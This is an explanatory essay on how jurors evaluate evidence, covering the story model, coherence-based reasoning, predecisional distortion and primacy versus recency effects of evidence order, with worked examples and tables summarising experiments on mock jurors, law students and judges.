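Connor Desai and colleagues filled in the network with participants' average estimates. The network gave a 42% probability that the victim was credible when others contradicted him and 70% when they didn't, close to the participants' own ratings. But it also raised, from 17% to 77%, the probability that he had provoked the defendant. Participants' belief in guilt changed far less than such a jump might suggest. The researchers think the participants were also considering things that the network left out.

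In *Coherence and Credibility in the Story-Model of Jurors’ Decision-Making*, Vorms and Lagnado (2019) ask whether "mental simulation" drives the evaluation of evidence. In the story model, jurors imagine how events could have unfolded, but they also need a way to decide which reports of those events to believe. In *Telling Stories*, Lagnado (2021) suggests adding causal models to the story model. He uses the Sally Clark case as an example, arguing that the prosecution's narrative overrode the correct use of statistical evidence.

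Legal training may help people test a story against the evidence. Hastie and Pennington observed four trial judges deciding two of the cases they had given to mock jurors. The judges also seemed to build stories, but they spent much more time than jurors on credibility and on whether the evidence supported the conclusions. Hastie and Pennington describe this as a pilot study, and four judges are too few to say how much the extra attention improved their decisions.

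### Opening statements and weak defences

An opening statement can give jurors the whole story before they hear any witnesses, so they can fit each piece of evidence into it as it arrives. Hastie writes that outlining a story in the opening statement makes a verdict that matches it more likely, other things being equal, but he gives no figures and cites no experiment for this.

Wells, Wrightsman and Miene studied opening statements in 1985 and found, according to Qiao and Lagnado's summary, that participants were more likely to acquit if the defence presented its case early. On this evidence, a defence lawyer who is allowed to delay the opening statement until the prosecution has finished would be unwise to do so.

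Any benefit in this result could come from having a story or from the timing, though. Moving the defence's statement forward gives jurors a way to organise the evidence, but it also lets them hear the defence's argument earlier. A cleaner test would keep the timing fixed and compare a statement that tells a story with one that makes the same claims in a jumbled order.

A weak defence story can be worse for the defendant than none. Hastie cites McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) for the finding that, when the prosecution's story was also weak, mock jurors convicted more often if they heard a weak defence story than if they heard no defence story.

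This result is hard to explain with a model that simply adds up the evidence, because even a weak point in the defendant's favour should then help a little, and it certainly shouldn't hurt. The story model can explain it, because in that model jurors compare the two accounts.

However, the jurors may not be making a mistake. They might reasonably expect an innocent defendant to usually have a better explanation, and so treat a bad one as a sign of guilt. A Bayesian model can include this inference by treating the weakness of the defence as evidence. But a defendant has no duty to explain anything, and an innocent person may have no good account because he wasn't there and doesn't know what happened.

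In the order experiment, when the prosecution used story order, 78% of students convicted if they heard the defence evidence in witness order, compared with 59% if they heard it in story order. This suggests that a defence lawyer with a good story should take care over how to tell it. Because every student heard defence evidence, the experiment doesn't show whether a defence that is hard to follow is worse than no defence.

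### How much can arrangement change a verdict?

Pennington and Hastie's experiment separates the effect of how each side's evidence was arranged from the effect of which side went first, because the prosecution always went first. The large differences it found therefore can't be primacy or recency effects in the sense of one side gaining from its place in the trial.

Qiao and Lagnado did the reverse and changed only which side came first. Among the 78 participants who judged each side's evidence as a whole, the order made no significant difference to the final probability of guilt or to verdicts. Arrangement clearly can matter when position doesn't, but the cases and methods differed too much to conclude that it always matters more.

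A lawyer in a real trial probably couldn't achieve differences as large as those in the hundred-sentence experiment. In full story order, jurors hear all the testimony about the start of the events before any about what happened next, so a court would have to keep calling the same witnesses back. Lawyers can choose the order of their witnesses and ask each one about events in sequence, but they can't easily interleave the testimony of several witnesses. They have much more freedom in their opening and closing speeches.

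The Johnson case also left plenty of room for persuasion, since about six in ten students convicted when both sides arranged their evidence the same way, and they had only two verdicts to choose from. Better organisation would presumably change fewer verdicts in a case where nearly everyone already agreed. Its effect also depends on how well the other side organises its case. The conviction rate was 63% when neither side used story order and 59% when both did, so two equally well-organised cases may largely cancel out each other's advantage. The large differences appeared when only one side's story was easy to follow.

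## How does an early leaning change the way later evidence is read?

A juror who finds the prosecution's story easy to follow may lean towards guilt before the defence has called a witness. Psychologists who study coherence-based reasoning argue that this leaning changes how the juror rates the evidence, including what they have already heard.

### Reasoning in both directions

Simon (2004), in *A Third View of the Black Box*, argues that in many legal decisions the facts lead people towards a conclusion, but the emerging conclusion also changes how they see the facts. A juror who begins to think that Johnson wanted revenge may doubt his testimony about Caldwell's razor, and without the razor, revenge looks more likely still. This account differs from the usual picture of good reasoning, in which people work from the evidence to a conclusion, and from the sceptics' view that people often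 reach a conclusion for reasons they aren't aware of and justify it afterwards. "Coherence" here means that all of a person's judgments about a case support the same verdict, which is broader than the coherence of a story.

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, model this with a variant of ECHO, the program Byrne used for jurors 109 and 128. Here too, linked claims and verdicts raise or lower each other's values until the values settle. A positive value means acceptance and a negative value means rejection. Because every link works in both directions, a verdict can change the value of the evidence. This process is called constraint satisfaction because each link is a constraint, and the final values satisfy as many constraints as possible.

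A small example shows how it works. The evidence comes from a theft case that Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, describe, but the numbers are invented. An eyewitness identifies a man accused of stealing from his employer, and the man paid off a debt soon after the theft. He has an alibi, and he says the money came from his sister, who was repaying a loan. Each item has a link of +0.5 to the verdict it supports and −0.5 to the other verdict. At each update,

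new value = old value + the sum of (link × neighbour's old value)

The juror starts out finding the eyewitness a little more convincing than the rest.

| | Start | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyewitness (for guilt) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Debt paid off (for guilt) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Alibi (for innocence) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Sister's loan (for innocence) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
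| Verdict: guilty | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Verdict: not guilty | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Coherence | 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.70 |

In the first update, "guilty" gains 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.2) from the evidence for guilt and loses 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.2) to the evidence for innocence, leaving it at 0.1. In the second update, the alibi loses 0.05 through its negative link to "guilty" and another 0.05 because the verdict it supports is now negative. By the third, the juror disbelieves the alibi, although nobody has said anything against it. The debt and the loan started equal and are now 0.6 apart. If the alibi had started at 0.4 and the eyewitness at 0.2, the same arithmetic would have produced the opposite verdict.

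The bottom row uses Simon and Read's formula for coherence. The formula multiplies the two values in each linked pair by each other and by the strength of their link, then adds up the results. The total rises as the juror's judgments become more consistent with one another.

These values would grow without limit if the updates continued. Holyoak and Simon's version prevents this by capping each value and shrinking it slightly at every update. It also has weaker links, and direct negative links between rival arguments and between the two verdicts. Their simulated judge began with weak opinions, none stronger than 0.28 in either direction, and favoured one verdict at 0.92 after 50 updates on the case. As with Byrne's simulation, the researchers chose the links themselves, so the result shows only that such a process could produce the pattern they had found in people.

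### Rating the same facts twice

Holyoak and Simon found that pattern by asking 54 students to rate the same points before and after they knew which side each one helped. The students played judges in a libel suit brought by a software company, Quest, against an investor, Jack Smith. Quest had gone bankrupt after Smith posted a negative message about it online. The two sides disagreed on six points, such as whether the message had caused the collapse and what Smith's motive was. They also disputed whether the Internet is more like a newspaper, to which libel law applies, or a telephone system, to which it does not.

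Before reading about the case, the students rated similar claims in short, separate scenarios. Holyoak and Simon converted the ratings to a scale from −5 to +5, on which positive numbers favour Quest. Students who would later decide for Quest averaged 0.37, and those who would decide for Smith averaged −0.20. After the verdict, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56, so the gap between the groups grew from about 0.6 to 3 points. The ratings also became more correlated. Of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict, 2 were significantly positive before the case and 20 were afterwards.

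The students had read new arguments between the two ratings, and good arguments should change people's minds, so a shift in their ratings alone could be reasonable. That second result matters because, if each student had weighed the six disputes separately, being persuaded about Smith's motive would not have made them more likely to think the Internet resembles a newspaper. Verdicts split 26 to 22, yet three-quarters of the students rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

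The experiment also bears on a question raised by the story experiments, whether people reach a verdict first and justify it later. Holyoak and Simon told 30 of the students to wait for another judge's ruling before deciding, and meanwhile collected a provisional leaning and a set of ratings. Those ratings already showed nearly the whole shift. Some of these students may have privately made up their minds, but six later switched sides, so the leaning wasn't always a settled decision. The main analysis leaves out those six. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports that when people changed their preferred decision, their evaluation of the facts changed to match.

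People seem not to notice the shift. In another of Holyoak and Simon's experiments, students tried to recall their original ratings within the same session. Those who had decided for Smith remembered an average rating of −0.81, but their actual average had been −0.34. A juror who misremembers like this will feel that the evidence supported the verdict all along.

### Leaning while the evidence is still coming in

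Holyoak and Simon's students had the whole case in front of them when they rated it. Jurors get the evidence in sequence, so an early leaning can affect how they read each new item. Psychologists call it predecisional distortion when people who have not yet decided read new evidence as favouring the side they already lean towards.

The American Psychological Association's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001) describes two experiments by Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo. In the first, 126 students read a civil case and 122 read a criminal one. They first watched a 20-minute video, shown to prospective jurors in Wisconsin, that warned against "hasty opinions or conclusions". They then read the background to the case and a series of witness statements. For each item, they marked which side it favoured, which verdict they were leaning towards, and how confident they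 were that this verdict would eventually win. The second experiment used the same method with 148 people from the jury pool at a Wisconsin courthouse.

Some distortion towards the leading verdict appeared in 75% of the students and 85% of the prospective jurors. If these percentages include everyone whose ratings tilted even slightly towards the leading verdict, chance alone would produce about 50%. The size of the distortion is more informative. It was about twice as large among the prospective jurors as among the students, and it increased with a person's confidence in the leading verdict. Carlson and Russo suggest that the prospective jurors brought firmer beliefs with them and so became confident earlier.

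This qualifies Bornstein's finding that students and other adults usually reach the same verdicts. The two groups may still reach those verdicts differently, and experiments on students could underestimate the effect of an early leaning. But Carlson and Russo asked everyone to say which side was ahead after each item of evidence. Real jurors don't have to do this, and being asked may have encouraged participants to take sides.

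*It Must Have Been Him* (Carbone, 2015) used a stricter design with 306 mock jurors. Carbone randomised both the order of the evidence and its direction, so that an item could point towards guilt for one juror and innocence for another. This meant that any agreement among the ratings couldn't come from a fixed sequence or from particular items that happened to fit together. The ratings still became more consistent as the case went on, and they shifted in line with jurors' initial leanings. Jurors who leaned towards guilt or innocence partway through then read ambiguous evidence in the same direction. Asking them to justify their decisions or to play devil's advocate made no difference. In a separate study, however, Carbone found no such shifts among public defenders, the state-paid lawyers for people who cannot afford their own.

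Carbone's jurors arrived at their leanings themselves, so their existing attitudes could have shaped both the leaning and how they read later evidence. Their general attitudes to prosecution and defence predicted the direction and size of their shifts. Someone who tends to trust the police might lean towards guilt and also read an ambiguous item as incriminating, without the leaning causing that reading.

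Marshall (2015), in *Predecisional Information Distortion of Trial Evidence*, avoided this problem by varying whether the first item strongly favoured guilt or innocence. The first item itself led people to read the other evidence as leaning the same way, whether or not they knew which side had presented it. The first item did not change their verdicts, but about 74% chose not guilty overall, and Marshall suggests that this general reluctance to convict may have hidden an effect.

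### Reinterpretation or double counting?

It is often sensible to let what you already believe affect how you treat a doubtful witness, although the word "distortion" implies a mistake. Suppose a juror thinks guilt is four times as likely as innocence, a probability of 80%. An alibi witness then gives testimony that the juror thinks is twice as likely if the defendant is innocent as if he is guilty. By Bayes' rule, the odds of guilt fall from 4:1 to 2:1, or 67%. If the alibi is true when he is innocent and false when he is guilty, the juror should now think there is a 67% chance that the witness is wrong.

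A second juror, who began at even odds, should finish at 33% and conclude that the same witness is probably right. The two disagree about the witness because they started with different beliefs, and neither has made an error. Both gave the testimony the same weight and moved towards innocence.

The first juror would be wrong to ignore the testimony and stay at 80% on the grounds that the other evidence points to guilt, so the witness is probably mistaken. The odds of 4 to 1 already include that other evidence, so using it again to dismiss the alibi counts it twice. Treating the supposedly false alibi as new evidence of guilt and going above 80% would be worse.

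The network in the table makes this kind of error. The eyewitness's value rose from 0.4 to 0.7 partly because the eyewitness had supported "guilty", which then supported the eyewitness. A properly calculated Bayesian network, like the one Connor Desai and colleagues built for the assault case, avoids the error by counting each piece of evidence once. Simon and Read still consider the two approaches compatible. They argue that the brain can only approximate Bayesian calculation, and cite work in which simple constraint-satisfaction networks came close to the rational answer.

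Whether a shift is a bias therefore depends partly on what the researcher asked. Jurors who are asked "Is this witness right?" should use everything they know, so their answers ought to change as the case develops. Their existing beliefs should matter much less when they are asked "Which side does this item favour?" Carlson and Russo asked the second kind of question, so their results are better evidence of bias. Even then, an item's meaning can depend on the rest of the case, as it did with Johnson's knife.

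In the theft case above, which Simon and Read describe, adding DNA evidence against the suspect made people trust the eyewitness more. That is reasonable, because two sources that point to the same man support each other. The clearest errors occur when people change their ratings because of something that has no bearing on the facts. Simon and Read also describe a study of a student accused of cheating in an exam. Some people learned that a drunk driver had killed her brother, which may be a reason for sympathy but isn't evidence about the exam. They became more inclined to think her innocent, and they read the facts of the case more favourably to her.

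Holyoak and Simon tried something similar by giving Smith either an honest or an unscrupulous past. Quest won 78% of the verdicts when Smith's past was unscrupulous and 28% when it was honest. Smith's past also affected whether students thought his message was true and whether they thought it had caused the collapse. A bad record might be a fair reason to doubt that the message was true, and perhaps that it caused the collapse. It is no reason to think the Internet resembles a newspaper, and the difference in students' views on that question was not statistically significant.

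### Why early evidence doesn't automatically win

The invented network shows how speaking first could be an advantage. All four items again start at 0.2, but this time the network runs one update with only the prosecution's two items before the defence's two are added. "Guilty" is already at 0.2 when the defence evidence arrives. Two updates later it is at 0.6, and both defence items have fallen to −0.2. Order alone has turned an evenly balanced case into a conviction, which is a primacy effect.

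That result assumes the new evidence enters at the same strength as the old. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, point out that people may pay most attention to whatever they heard last, which would give it extra weight. If the defence items enter the network at 0.4 because they are fresh, "guilty" still wins, but at 0.6 "not guilty" overtakes it and keeps growing, which is a recency effect. Engel and colleagues conclude that coherence-based reasoning is consistent with either a primacy or a recency effect, and they ran experiments to see which would appear.

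Simon and Read also expect early information to have more influence generally, because people take it at face value before a leaning has formed. But they add that in a difficult case a person may alternate between two interpretations, which could favour the one considered later. The outcome depends on how firm the juror's opinion is when the other side speaks, and on how much attention the newest evidence gets. The network's designer has to assume both, so only experiments that reverse the order can show which effect is stronger.

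## Does the first or the last evidence count for more?

The invented network gave the advantage to either the first speaker or the last, depending on how much weight its designer gave to fresh evidence. Only experiments can show what people do. According to Temple Law School, Lawson predicted in a 1968 law journal article, with "a reasonably high degree of confidence", that primacy effects influence jurors, but most experiments since then have found recency effects.

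Three of the newer studies tested people with legal training. Enescu and Kuhn (2012), in *Serial effects of evidence on legal decision-making*, sent a filmed trial to Swiss judges. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2022), in *Law and order effects*, recruited law students, and Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, gave real Polish cases to judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. The main evidence for primacy is older and comes from Stone (1969) and D. C. Pennington (not the Nancy Pennington of the story model), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony* (1982). Insko (1962), Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli (1972) and Furnham (1986) also ran early tests. *The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* (2021) reports a newer series of tests that varied the strength of the evidence.

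| Study | Participants | What changed places | Outcome measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insko (1962) | Mock jurors | Each side's statement | Judgment of the case | Primacy or recency, depending on which side dealt with the counter-evidence |
| Stone (1969) | Mock jurors | Each side's case | Verdict | Primacy |
| Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli (1972) | Mock jurors | Each side's case, and its weak and strong arguments | Judgment of the case | Recency in three of four conditions |
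| D. C. Pennington (1982) | Mock jurors | Witnesses and their testimony | Verdict | Primacy, but recency after an overnight break |
| Furnham (1986) | Mock jurors | Prosecution and defence evidence | Successive judgments | Recency |
| Costabile and Klein (2005) | Mock jurors | One incriminating item | Verdict | Recency |
| Enescu and Kuhn (2012) | 208 Swiss criminal judges | Three witnesses | Verdict | Recency for one witness |
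| *The effect of evidence order on jurors’ verdicts* (2021) | Mock jurors | Strong and weak items | Verdict | Recency when the last item was strong |
| Maegherman and colleagues (2022) | 407 law students | Incriminating and exonerating items | Rating of guilt and verdict | Recency in ratings, no effect on verdicts |
| Wojciechowski and colleagues (2025) | 80 legal professionals, 40 others | Incriminating and exonerating halves of a case | Rating of guilt | Recency |
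| Qiao and Lagnado (2025) | 159 people recruited online | Each side's evidence | Rating of guilt and verdict | Recency when people judged after every item, otherwise no effect |

Many more studies find a recency effect than a primacy effect. But the reviews by Wojciechowski and colleagues and by Engel and colleagues list the results without combining them into an average effect. An average would be hard to interpret anyway, since some researchers changed the position of one witness and others swapped the order of two whole cases.

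### The early experiments

Insko gave mock jurors one statement from each side. Some statements argued only for their own side, while others also discussed and dismissed the opposing evidence. According to Engel and colleagues' summary, there was a recency effect when the first statement ignored the opposing evidence and the second addressed it. There was a primacy effect when jurors knew from the start that the facts were in dispute and the statement that addressed the opposing evidence came first.

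The side that answered its opponent did better in both positions, so the experiment tested rebuttal as much as order.

Stone's jurors read one side's case, marked a tentative verdict, read the other side's case and marked another. They then all heard the same forceful closing speech by the prosecution. Whichever case came first had the advantage. However, the second case was no longer fresh in jurors' minds when they made their final decision, because the speech came in between, and this may have weakened any recency effect.

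In the experiment by Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli, two people played the lawyers and presented their arguments aloud. The researchers changed which side went first and whether each side built up from weak arguments to strong ones or began with the strong ones. Thibaut and Walker later claimed that recency effects are pervasive in criminal trials.

D. C. Pennington tested this claim, arguing that earlier experiments had simulated court procedure poorly. Pennington kept the structure of a criminal trial, using rape cases, and changed the order of the witnesses and of what each one said. Jurors convicted most often when the strongest witnesses for guilt came first and gave their most incriminating testimony first. According to Enescu and Kuhn's summary, though, the effect reversed when an overnight recess separated the two sides' evidence, so the original result is a poor guide to trials that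 last a week.

### Does late evidence win because jurors remember it?

Furnham repeated a 1959 experiment in which people gave successive judgments as the prosecution and defence evidence arrived, and again found that later evidence counted for more. In four studies, Costabile and Klein varied the position of a single piece of incriminating evidence. Mock jurors convicted more often when the last witness gave it than when the first witness did, whether or not it was admissible, and despite instructions to withhold judgment until they had heard everything.

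Costabile and Klein suggested that late evidence counts for more because jurors remember it more easily when they decide. Their analysis supports this, but, as with Pennington and Hastie's memory test, the causation could partly run the other way. A juror who has voted to convict may remember the incriminating item better because it fits the verdict.

An early leaning can colour later evidence even when the final decision shows a recency effect. In a 2016 experiment that Maegherman and colleagues describe, Charman and colleagues showed participants DNA evidence and an alibi. The item participants saw first affected how they evaluated the second, but the second had more influence on their overall assessment of guilt. A juror could therefore read the alibi sceptically because of the DNA evidence and still give it more weight than if it had come first.

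### Swiss judges and a traffic accident

In Enescu and Kuhn's study, judges watched a 20-minute film of the trial of a driver accused of negligently injuring a motorcyclist and neglecting his duties after the accident. A forensic expert testified that paint from the defendant's car very probably matched paint on the motorcycle. A friend of the defendant gave him an alibi, and a teacher who did not know him said the car at the scene was a different colour. The researchers made six versions of the film, one for each possible order of the three witnesses. In every version, the defendant spoke at the end and repeated his alibi.

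The researchers sent the film to all 1,831 criminal judges in Switzerland. Only 208 (11%) answered, and about half of them were lay judges with no legal training. *Sentencing*, the project's earlier report (Kuhn and Enescu, 2007), gives the verdicts for each order. Of the 207 judges who gave a verdict, 36 convicted. The table regroups the verdicts by the position of each witness.

| Convictions when the witness appeared | First | Second | Last |
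|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (prosecution) | 15 of 74 (20%) | 10 of 76 (13%) | 11 of 57 (19%) |
| Friend (defence) | 6 of 59 (10%) | 12 of 75 (16%) | 18 of 73 (25%) |
| Teacher (defence) | 15 of 74 (20%) | 14 of 56 (25%) | 7 of 77 (9%) |

The teacher's evidence helped the defence most when it came last, a statistically significant difference (p = .04). The friend's evidence seemed to help most when it came first, although this could easily be chance (p = .09). The position of the expert's evidence made no clear difference (p = .47). Enescu and Kuhn conclude that the teacher's evidence produced a recency effect, and suggest that order may matter mainly for one central witness.

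The evidence for this is weak. Running three tests on the same verdicts gives three chances of a false positive, and the usual correction would require a p-value below about .017. The effect also comes entirely from one version of the film, in which the friend spoke first, the expert second and the teacher last. None of the 35 judges who saw it convicted. In the other version that ended with the teacher, 7 of 42 judges convicted (17%), the same as the overall rate.

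Kuhn and Enescu sent everyone in the same court the same film so that judges wouldn't discover that other orders existed. If a few lenient courts happened to receive the version with no convictions, they could have produced that result even if the order had no effect. The response rate was also lower than the 30% to 40% the researchers had expected, as in an earlier survey, which adds to the uncertainty.

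The strength of the testimony also doesn't explain why only the teacher's position mattered. The judges rated the friend's testimony 5.8 and the teacher's 5.3 on a seven-point scale, where higher numbers meant better for the defence. But they rated the teacher's testimony as more helpful to the defendant when it came last.

### Ratings that moved and verdicts that didn't

Maegherman and colleagues controlled the evidence better. Law students read about a taxi driver's murder and a suspect whom the police had caught running nearby. The students then received four items of evidence: an eyewitness identification, a hair comparison, a shoeprint comparison and CCTV footage. Each item had an incriminating and an exonerating version. For example, the eyewitness either picked the suspect out of a line-up or was confident that the culprit wasn't in it. In earlier tests, people had rated all the items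 as similarly strong.

The students rated the likelihood of guilt from 0 to 100 after the description of the case, after two items and after all four. The averages for the four groups that received mixed evidence were:

| Order of evidence | Description only | After two items | After four items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two incriminating, then two exonerating | 46.4 | 71.2 | 42.3 |
| Two exonerating, then two incriminating | 48.0 | 27.0 | 52.5 |
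| Alternating, ending with exonerating | 45.0 | 43.0 | 42.7 |
| Alternating, ending with incriminating | 47.6 | 54.8 | 54.6 |

The researchers had preregistered a prediction of primacy, expecting students who first saw two incriminating items to stick to the view that the suspect was guilty. Instead, those students finished about 10 points lower than the students who saw the incriminating items last (p = .014). The students didn't rate the later items as more important to their decision, so they seem to have been unaware of the effect.

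Maegherman and colleagues combined the two alternating groups and found that together they did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. But the two alternating groups finished 12 points apart, and each gave a final rating close to that of the non-alternating group that had ended with the same kind of evidence. Alternating the evidence apparently reduced the swings in opinion along the way but did not remove the recency effect.

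Order had no significant effect on whether the students would convict (p = .461). This makes Maegherman and colleagues tentatively optimistic about trials, since courts deliver verdicts rather than ratings. The optimism may be premature, because a shift in ratings changes a verdict only for people close to their threshold for convicting. If everyone needed to be at least 90% sure to convict, and the ratings followed a bell curve with the averages and spread in this experiment, about 3% would convict if the exonerating evidence came last and about 4% if the incriminating evidence did. With around 70 students in each group, the experiment had almost no chance of detecting such a small difference.

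In a closer case, or among people with a lower standard of proof, the same shift could change more verdicts. In Qiao and Lagnado's experiment, participants who responded after every item put the probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution's evidence came last and 48% when it came first, and they convicted more often when it came last. That shift in probability was nearly twice as large as the law students'. Costabile and Klein's results and the 2021 series also show that order can affect verdicts, so the law students' verdicts are an exception and don't prove that recency affects only ratings.

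### Does legal experience protect against recency?

Judges may take more care than law students. Wojciechowski and colleagues tested 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 defence lawyers and 40 people with no legal background. All of them read summaries of six real criminal cases, each with an incriminating half and an exonerating half, and rated the suspect's guilt.

Every group gave higher ratings when the incriminating half came last. Converted to a 100-point scale, the difference was 21 points for people without legal training, 14 for judges, 12 for prosecutors and 8 for defence lawyers. The professionals' smaller figures may reflect their experience, but the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* gave the same cases to two AI models, and both showed a recency effect, though it was weaker in the newer model.

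The participants read the cases at home, so nobody could check that they read the halves in the intended order. This is less of a worry because psychology students showed the same effect under supervision. A more serious limitation is that nobody gave a verdict. The study is good evidence that legal experience doesn't make people immune to recency when they rate guilt, but it doesn't show how often recency would lead a judge to convict the wrong person.

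### Strong evidence or late evidence?

D. C. Pennington found that jurors convicted most often when the strongest evidence of guilt came first, but the 2021 series found more guilty verdicts when strong evidence came last. Both sets of researchers varied the position of strong evidence, so the results may not apply to evidence in general.

The 2021 series began with a murder trial that had four items of evidence, two strong and two weak. In the first two studies, the fingerprints and a videotaped confession were strong, while the DNA and an eyewitness were weak. The next study made the DNA strong and the fingerprints weak. The result held, so it probably doesn't depend on something peculiar to fingerprint evidence. The last study tested specifically for primacy, using a new trial with six items, and found none.

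These comparisons don't show whether a strong finish helps the prosecution or a weak finish hurts it. Either effect could make jurors convict more often after a strong final item than after a weak one. The advice to a prosecutor would be much the same in both cases, but only the first would mean that late evidence gets extra weight.

The same confusion can arise when an experimenter swaps the two sides. Qiao and Lagnado kept each side's items in a fixed order, so swapping the sides also changed which item came last. If the prosecution's last item happened to be its best, the swap would exaggerate the benefit of going second. Maegherman and colleagues reduced this problem by matching the strength of their items beforehand. Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli dealt with it by reversing the order of weak and strong arguments within each side's case, although recency was not significant in one of their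 four conditions.

An argument's strength may well matter more than its position. Saad varied both in a mock stabbing case with 224 participants, and the strength of the prosecution's arguments significantly influenced their verdicts. Order mainly affected ratings of how culpable the defendant was, and mainly among people who scored low on "need for cognition", meaning they don't much enjoy effortful thinking. People who scored high relied on the strength of the arguments instead.

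### From twenty minutes to several days

All of this evidence comes from short cases. The Swiss film lasted 20 minutes, and the Polish participants took 20 to 50 minutes to finish all their cases. Experiments like these can show that order alone can change a judgment, but not how large the effect would be after a week in court, or even whether it would go in the same direction.

Delays could strengthen or weaken recency, depending on when they occur. Maegherman and colleagues cite studies in which longer gaps between pieces of information increased recency, while a longer gap between the last piece and the judgment reduced it. A long trial has both kinds of gap. Jurors may hear the defence's witnesses days after the prosecution's, which should favour the defence. But closing speeches, the judge's instructions and deliberation all come between the last witness and the verdict, so that advantage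 may have faded by then. In most of these experiments, participants decide as soon as the evidence ends, when recency should be strongest.

Short cases also separate the two sides more neatly than a trial does. In court, cross-examination raises doubts about the incriminating evidence long before the defence presents its own evidence. The last two rows of the law students' table suggest that mixing the evidence keeps opinion near the middle during the case, though each of those students saw only four items.

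The accusation always comes first, however the witnesses are arranged. In a 1938 experiment by Weld and Roff, which Enescu and Kuhn describe, participants heard the testimony of eleven witnesses from a real trial. After hearing only the charge, 33 of the 50 already thought the defendant guilty. A recency effect still appeared in all four witness orders Weld and Roff tried, so this early suspicion did not stop later testimony from shifting people's opinions.

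The real court setting closest to these experiments may be a minor criminal case in the Netherlands. Maegherman and colleagues point out that a single judge hears such cases and decides at the end of the hearing, with the evidence still fresh. But the judge has usually read the case file beforehand, and the file contains mostly incriminating material.

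## Why do some experiments find primacy and others recency?

Most experiments on the order of evidence find recency, but Stone and D. C. Pennington found primacy. Qiao and Lagnado found recency in one group of participants and no clear effect in another. Psychologists have tried to explain these differences by how participants give their judgments, how long and complicated the case is, and when delays occur. They usually start from a standard under which order makes no difference.

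### When order shouldn't matter

That standard is Bayes' rule, under which a juror multiplies the odds of guilt by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The ratio is above 1 if the evidence points to guilt and below 1 if it points to innocence. Suppose the juror starts at even odds, a fingerprint has a ratio of 4, and an alibi has a ratio of 1/4. If the fingerprint comes first, the odds go from 1:1 to 4:1 (80%) and back to 1:1 (50%). If the alibi comes first, they go to 1:4 (20%) and back to 1:1. The juror finishes at 50% either way because the order of multiplication doesn't change the result.

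This calculation assumes that the items are independent given guilt or innocence, meaning that once the juror knows whether the defendant did it, the fingerprint gives no further information about the alibi. It also assumes that each item has a fixed strength.

Even when pieces of evidence aren't independent, their order makes no difference if the juror allows for the overlap. If two witnesses have compared notes, whichever testifies second adds little, and the final odds are the same in either order. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) describes a Bayesian model in which order effects arise when a person believes that two questions are correlated, but that model concerns the order in which someone answers questions rather than hears evidence.

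It is less safe to assume that evidence has a fixed strength, because lawyers choose what to present. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) studied this in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, using a game that 723 people completed. Two contestants could see five sticks, each one to nine inches long, that were hidden from the judge. One contestant wanted the judge to think that the average length was over five inches, and the other wanted the judge to think it was under. Each could reveal one stick.

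Participants first predicted which stick a contestant would show and then played the judge. About two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these people saw a stick only one inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint, their belief in that side averaged 35 on a 100-point scale where 50 was neutral, while the others stayed at 50.

Similarly, a juror who assumes that lawyers open with their best witness could reasonably count a weak witness against the side that called him if he testifies first, but not if he testifies in the middle of the case. Order would then affect the verdict without any mistake in reasoning. Wojciechowski and colleagues note that anyone can reconcile order effects with Bayes' rule by treating the order as further evidence, but they object that this doesn't predict whether primacy or recency will result.

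A small departure from Bayes' rule can also produce primacy. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) describes a person who is unsure what to believe and so considers several starting probabilities. After the first information arrives, she keeps only some of them and applies Bayes' rule to those from then on. The first information has more influence than later information because it determines which probabilities she keeps.

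### The belief-adjustment model

The best-known explanation of order effects is the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in its main form in 1992. In this model, a person has a current belief and adjusts it for each new item of evidence. Barnett and colleagues compare their own account with the "adding" version:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖsₖ

- Sₖ is the belief in guilt after item number k, from 0 (certainly innocent) to 1 (certainly guilty).
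- Sₖ₋₁ is the belief just before that item, so S₀ is the starting belief.
- sₖ is the item's strength, from −1 (strongest evidence of innocence) to +1 (strongest evidence of guilt).
- wₖ is the weight the person gives the item.

The weight depends on the current belief. For evidence of innocence, wₖ = αSₖ₋₁, and for evidence of guilt, wₖ = β(1 − Sₖ₋₁). Here α and β are the person's sensitivity to each kind of evidence, from 0 (ignores it) to 1 (fully sensitive).

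At full sensitivity, an item of strength −0.6 removes 60% of a juror's belief in guilt, which is a large drop from 0.9 and a small one from 0.2. An item of strength +0.6 closes 60% of the remaining distance to certainty of guilt. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect, because evidence has the most impact on people who believed the opposite.

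The table works through both orders for a juror who starts at 0.5.

| Order | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt, then innocence | 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.80 | 0.80 − (0.80 × 0.6) = 0.32 |
| Innocence, then guilt | 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.20 | 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.6) = 0.68 |

The first step is the same as in the Bayesian example, where the fingerprint took the juror to 80% if it came first and the alibi took the juror to 20% if it came first. The second item should bring the juror back to 50%, but in this model it pushes the juror well past 50%, so the side that goes last wins.

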